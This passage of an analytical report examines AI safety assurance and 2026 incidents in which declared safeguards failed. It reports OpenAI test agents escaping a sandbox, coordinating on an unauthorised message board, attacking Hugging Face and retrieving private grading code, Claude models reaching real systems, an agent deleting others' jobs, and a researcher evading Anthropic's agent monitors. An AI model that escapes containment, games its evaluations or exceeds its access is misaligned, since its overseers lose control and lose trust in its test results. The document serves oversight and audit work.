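| Assurance case, if cases only persuade | 90% | 60% |

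The researchers would need about 100 reviews of flawed systems in each group to tell 40% from 60% reliably. They should also record how many hours each method took and how many flaws the authors found while writing, since supporters think much of the benefit comes at that stage.

Some reviewers in both groups should also be told to assume that the system has a flaw and to find it. This would test the defenders' claim that deliberately searching for defeaters overcomes confirmation bias. If reviewers with a checklist did as well as reviewers with an assurance case when both were given this instruction, the benefit would come from looking for flaws, and organisations could get it without preparing a structured argument.

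## What incidents and outside reviews show about declared safeguards

Several AI organisations have found accidental flaws in their own safeguards and described them publicly, though nobody has run the experiment with planted flaws. Their accounts bear on two disputes, over whether companies operate the safeguards they declare and over whether safeguards fail mainly because of advanced attackers or because of ordinary gaps, such as a wrong setting or a stolen key.

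The fullest account comes from the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's most capable models come with classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. These are misuse safeguards, but their failure matters for security too, because a claim that a filter covers all conversations has the same form as a claim that an approval rule covers all access to the model weights, and can fail in the same way.

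Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. About 50,000 contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers in its threat model.

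The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It switched off both the filters and the record of anything they would have flagged. An engineer who checked the records would have found no alerts about contractors, just as if all 50,000 had behaved well. The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) argues that a gap of this kind is "not a minor incident regardless of outcome".

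### What the search of old transcripts found

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the stored conversations for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful answers so that the developer can fix them. The other 62 came from neither source.

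Staff read all 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

This is much better evidence than an empty log, but it has limits. If five of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about 66% of the time. Misuse would also be hard to recognise in these transcripts, because red-teamers ask for harmful content as part of their job. Staff read only what the search flagged, so the result also depends on how often the search overlooks a harmful conversation. Anthropic could estimate this by counting how many of the red-teaming exercises the search flagged, since it already knows that people were asking for harmful content in them.

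Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and someone making a weapon would probably need help over several weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disagrees with part of this reasoning because he thinks a single conversation could help a great deal if it removed the one obstacle holding somebody back. A contractor could also get sustained help through many short conversations, although nearly all the traffic was presumably ordinary paid work.

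### The corrected rating

In February 2026, with the filters still off, Anthropic had published its first risk report and rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August it changed that past rating to "low", because the February report had not considered the feedback platforms "as a risk surface". (It also raised its current rating for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, from "very low" to "low". As Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports, that was a response to recent cybersecurity incidents.)

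There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic lied in February. The staff who wrote the report didn't know about the gap, so they could describe the safeguards honestly and still be wrong. A law against false statements, such as California's, does little about such errors because it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An example with invented figures shows why finding one gap should reduce confidence in other safeguards. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is careful, with hidden gaps in 2% of its safeguards, and a 20% chance that it is careless, with hidden gaps in 20%. The chance of a gap in any given safeguard is then about 6%. If the reader examines one safeguard and finds a gap, the company is probably careless, and the chance of a gap in the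 next safeguard rises to about 15%. A developer that repairs one gap without lowering its confidence in its other safeguards has therefore ignored part of the evidence.

### The contractors' key

The other incident on these platforms was a security failure. After an outsider alerted Anthropic to a problem in April 2026, the company found that several contractors at outside data-labeling firms had exploited a software flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. This access remained open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological filters.

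Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, and they did not enter the company's core networks.

The 90 minutes show that Anthropic responded quickly after it received the tip, but not how long the contractors had access. An assurance case should therefore have separate claims for preventing unauthorised use, detecting it and stopping it.

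| What happened | Claim it contradicts | Narrower claim the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|
| The filters did not run on contractor traffic | The filters check every conversation with people outside the company | The filters check conversations on a stated list of services |
| The same setting stopped the logging | The logs would reveal any misuse | A later search of stored conversations found no clear misuse |
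| Contractors used a key they should not have had | Only approved people can use restricted models | Nobody used this key to copy model weights |
| An outside tip revealed the problem | Monitoring detects unauthorised use | Staff stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it |

A claim of full coverage needs evidence that the list of services is complete, and testing the filters can't provide that. Anthropic's filters could have passed every test on its main service throughout the eleven months. The reviewer would have had to raise a different defeater, that some traffic never reaches the filters.

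### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed test environment.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed test settings and retrieved private grading code (quoted in Mowshowitz's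 *AI #195*, November 2026).

OpenAI's isolation did not work in practice as designed. METR's investigation also found problems that OpenAI's explanation of the escape doesn't cover. An unknown flaw may explain how agents got out, but a reviewer would also want to know why 1,200 of them could communicate and why nobody stopped the attack sooner.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The allegation is unproven, but the dispute depends on what a developer can foresee, which an assurance case should also address. Although a developer cannot foresee a particular unknown flaw, it can foresee that its test environment will contain some, which is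 why RAND asks for several independent layers of protection at its higher security levels. The lawsuit could produce evidence, since a court can order a company to hand over internal records that it would never publish.

### Anthropic's own test environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models could reach these systems without breaking out of the test environment, because the outside organisation that ran it had left it connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

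Anthropic states that its internal security did not contribute to these incidents. That may be accurate, depending on what the company counts as internal. The unfiltered traffic, the contractors' key and the misconfigured tests all involved outside organisations working with Anthropic's models. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy that spring as part of a large security programme, but it acknowledges that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. It also admits that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense" in the tests.

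In another failure, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources, and old instructions led the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks. Staff discovered the problem because one of those agents deleted many of other people's computing jobs. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's use of AI nor the agents. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, though its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees.

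### Advanced attackers or ordinary gaps

Organisations that review AI companies have ordinary security gaps too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both events as near misses.

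| Incident | What failed | Did it require an advanced attack? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Nobody revoked an exposed key | No |
| Anthropic's contractor traffic | A setting switched off the filters | No, there was no attacker |
| The contractors' key | A flaw in a data collection platform | Probably not |
| Claude's access to real systems | A test environment was online by mistake | No |
| METR's two near misses | A stolen key and an exposed connection | Probably not |
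| Hugging Face | Agents found an unknown flaw | Yes |

Five of these six cases support the view that ordinary gaps cause most failures. A project should be able to list its keys and settings before it spends money on defences against spies.

But the list can't show how common advanced attacks are, because the most advanced ones rarely become public, as many of RAND's experts pointed out. Suppose that ordinary gaps and advanced attacks each caused 100 failures, and that companies found and published 20% of the failures from ordinary gaps but only 1% of those from advanced attacks. The public would learn of 20 ordinary failures and one advanced one, a more lopsided record than the table shows. None of the six cases involved the theft of a leading developer's weights, which RAND's highest levels should prevent. The cases are therefore weak evidence against planning for state attackers.

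The Hugging Face incident also complicates the distinction. Finding an unknown flaw has usually taken expensive human skill, which is partly why a hospital could leave such attacks out of its threat model. At OpenAI, large numbers of AI agents did this during a test. If attackers can rent similar agents, ordinary criminals may be able to try attacks that once required a well-funded team. But this was one incident at a leading developer, with its normal safeguards switched off for the test, so it doesn't establish that ordinary criminals can already do this.

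### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed published outside checks of an AI company. They mostly concern risks from AI systems that speed up research or act against their developers' wishes, and are not audits of how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR thought the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample and wording. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests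 of the model.

A reviewer can find that a claim is probably true but poorly argued. This finding is useful because a company that relies on poor arguments will eventually use one to support a false claim.

METR had more access when it reviewed the August report. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

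In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low in July, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. That threshold is reached when AI's contribution doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two and stated that it was plausible the company had exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

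Here the published statement was stronger than the confidential evidence justified. The hospital had tried to avoid this error when it shortened its assurance case. An outsider with only the public text couldn't have found the discrepancy. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had now met its threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

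METR has also tested a safeguard in operation. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic in February and March, trying to defeat the software that monitors the company's AI agents. Playing the part of a misbehaving model, the researcher succeeded with modest effort (METR 2026). METR still thought the models of the time would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught them planning it. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses. An exercise like this gives much more evidence about whether a declared safeguard works than a review of documents does, and someone could run a similar one on the protection of weights.

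### How redactions limit a review

Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions in the November assessment, but it could remove confidential information from the published text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead as well as the public, and readers can't tell how much each purpose mattered.

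METR could at least tell readers when its findings depended on evidence they couldn't see. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four companies, stated that, except where noted, no company had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. In November, METR said that readers couldn't see most of the important evidence. Readers could therefore trust the earlier argument on its merits and know that the later one rested heavily on METR's judgement.

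The terms of a review also affect how far readers should trust it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. But readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews a company with a veto has blocked, so a review published under those terms is weaker evidence than the same review without a veto.

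No comparable public review covers Anthropic's protection of its weights. The August report lists ten controls, as the February one did, but Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them and did not reveal which six. Readers now know that most of the declared controls have caveats, but they can't tell whether these concern three backup accounts or half the company.

Anthropic also had its own model review the misalignment section. An instance of Claude Mythos 5, with access to internal messages, documents and code, spent 24 minutes checking whether the section left out or misrepresented what the company knew. Its review described the section as largely faithful, but noted that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident and argued that the company could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. An AI reviewer can search far more records in 24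 minutes than a person could, but this review can't replace an outside check because Anthropic built the reviewer and chose what it could read.

### Who can order a review

Most of these reviews took place because Anthropic agreed to them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's body of outside trustees, can request an external review of a risk report, but had not done so when the August report came out. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators. Wider access should make it easier to find where the systems differ from the documents, but it also gives attackers more accounts and computers to target, as METR's own near misses illustrate.

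Companies may not answer all the questions politicians ask about incidents. On 10 August the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, published a letter asking Anthropic for details of the three July incidents and complaining that it had not released the logs. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a second letter, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that the company had reviewed 141,006 test runs without fully explaining which models, dates and kinds of test they covered, or whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. These questions are reasonable, because readers can't conclude much from a search that found three incidents without knowing what it covered.

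Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Congress should subpoena METR's full report. A subpoena would get around the company's veto, but members of Congress would still need technical reviewers to judge the evidence.

### Security audits and government buyers

Ajeya Cotra of METR warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI might escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026), she adds that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an auditor could prove wrong. Security auditors have an easier task because they can check whether a second person approved each request to access the model weights, and they have decades of experience with access records.

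A SOC 2 Type 2 audit, which examines whether controls worked over several months, could in principle have found a gap like Anthropic's. Suppose contractors produced 2% of all conversations. An auditor who sampled 100 at random would have about an 87% chance of including at least one from a contractor, and could then ask for the filter's decision on it. But if the company gave the auditor a list of services that left out the contractor platforms, the sample would include no contractor conversations, however large it was.

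In the Alan Turing Institute's model for national security buyers, designed by Powell and Oswald, the supplier first completes a "system card", a structured document with evidence about the system's legal position, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. The buyer then assesses whether that evidence shows that the system meets the buyer's needs. Unlike METR, the buyer can refuse to buy if the supplier withholds important evidence.

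A supplier's card would not by itself have solved the problem of the missing filters. In February, an honest supplier in Anthropic's position would have written that its models had biological filters, so the buyer would have received a sincere but incomplete card. The buyer would have needed to test the service it planned to use, and even then it would have learned nothing about the contractors' platform. A small buyer may also have little power over a supplier with thousands of other customers. Supplier cards work best when the buyer is important to the supplier and employs people who can test the service as well as read the card.

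### Companies that disclose more look worse

Much of the evidence on these incidents comes from Anthropic's own reports, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's safeguards are unusually bad, since a company that neither looks for gaps nor reports them will have a clean public record.

The number of failures a company publishes depends on how many occur, how many it finds and how many of those it discloses. Suppose one company has 10 failures, finds eight and publishes them all, while another has 30, finds six and publishes one. The second company's public record looks better because it shows one-eighth as many failures, even though the company had three times as many.

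Mowshowitz found the August report mildly reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal so many of them. But his judgement depended on the company not having left out the worst ones, and the fully redacted incident shows that readers can't simply assume this. Reporting some failures is evidence that a company is willing to disclose them, but readers can't tell from it what share of the failures the company has disclosed.

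Customers and regulators could make the problem worse by punishing the companies that report the most. If a hospital rejected a supplier for publishing a gap in its safeguards and chose one that had published nothing, other suppliers would learn not to publish theirs. The hospital would do better to ask both suppliers how they search for gaps, how many they found last year and how long each had lasted. A supplier that had found none would need to show evidence that it had searched.

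### Evidence that would settle both disputes

Reviewers could check whether declared safeguards match those in operation by comparing two independent counts. A company's computing records show how many conversations its models handled, and the filter's records should show how many it checked. In Anthropic's case, the two totals would have differed by up to 133 million by the end. Reviewers could make the same comparison for weights, since every copy in the storage system's records should have a matching approval.

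Companies could also send every service a harmless test message each day that the filter should block. If a service answered the message, staff would know within a day that its filter was off. The list of services could still be incomplete, so an outside reviewer should build a separate list from network and billing records.

These checks would provide evidence about the industry if reviewers carried them out unannounced at several developers and published the results in a common format. Public reports would deserve considerable trust if reviewers found 98 of 100 declared safeguards operating everywhere the companies claimed, but if they found only 70, readers should treat a declaration as little more than a statement of intent.

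Resolving the dispute about attackers would require a record of failures that doesn't depend on which companies choose to publish. Regulators could require confidential reports of every serious failure and near miss, including its cause, and publish the totals. Investigators would assess whether a routine safeguard would have stopped each one. This record would still miss undetected attacks, so governments would need to add what their intelligence agencies know.

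Controlled attacks, like the exercises Nevo proposes, could fill part of that gap. One team of testers would have only ordinary logins and published techniques, while another could also use unknown flaws and recruited insiders. If the first team reached the weights in eight of ten exercises and the second in nine, developers should fix routine weaknesses first. If the first team succeeded only once and the second eight times, the routine safeguards would be working, and the case for spending on defences against states would be much stronger.
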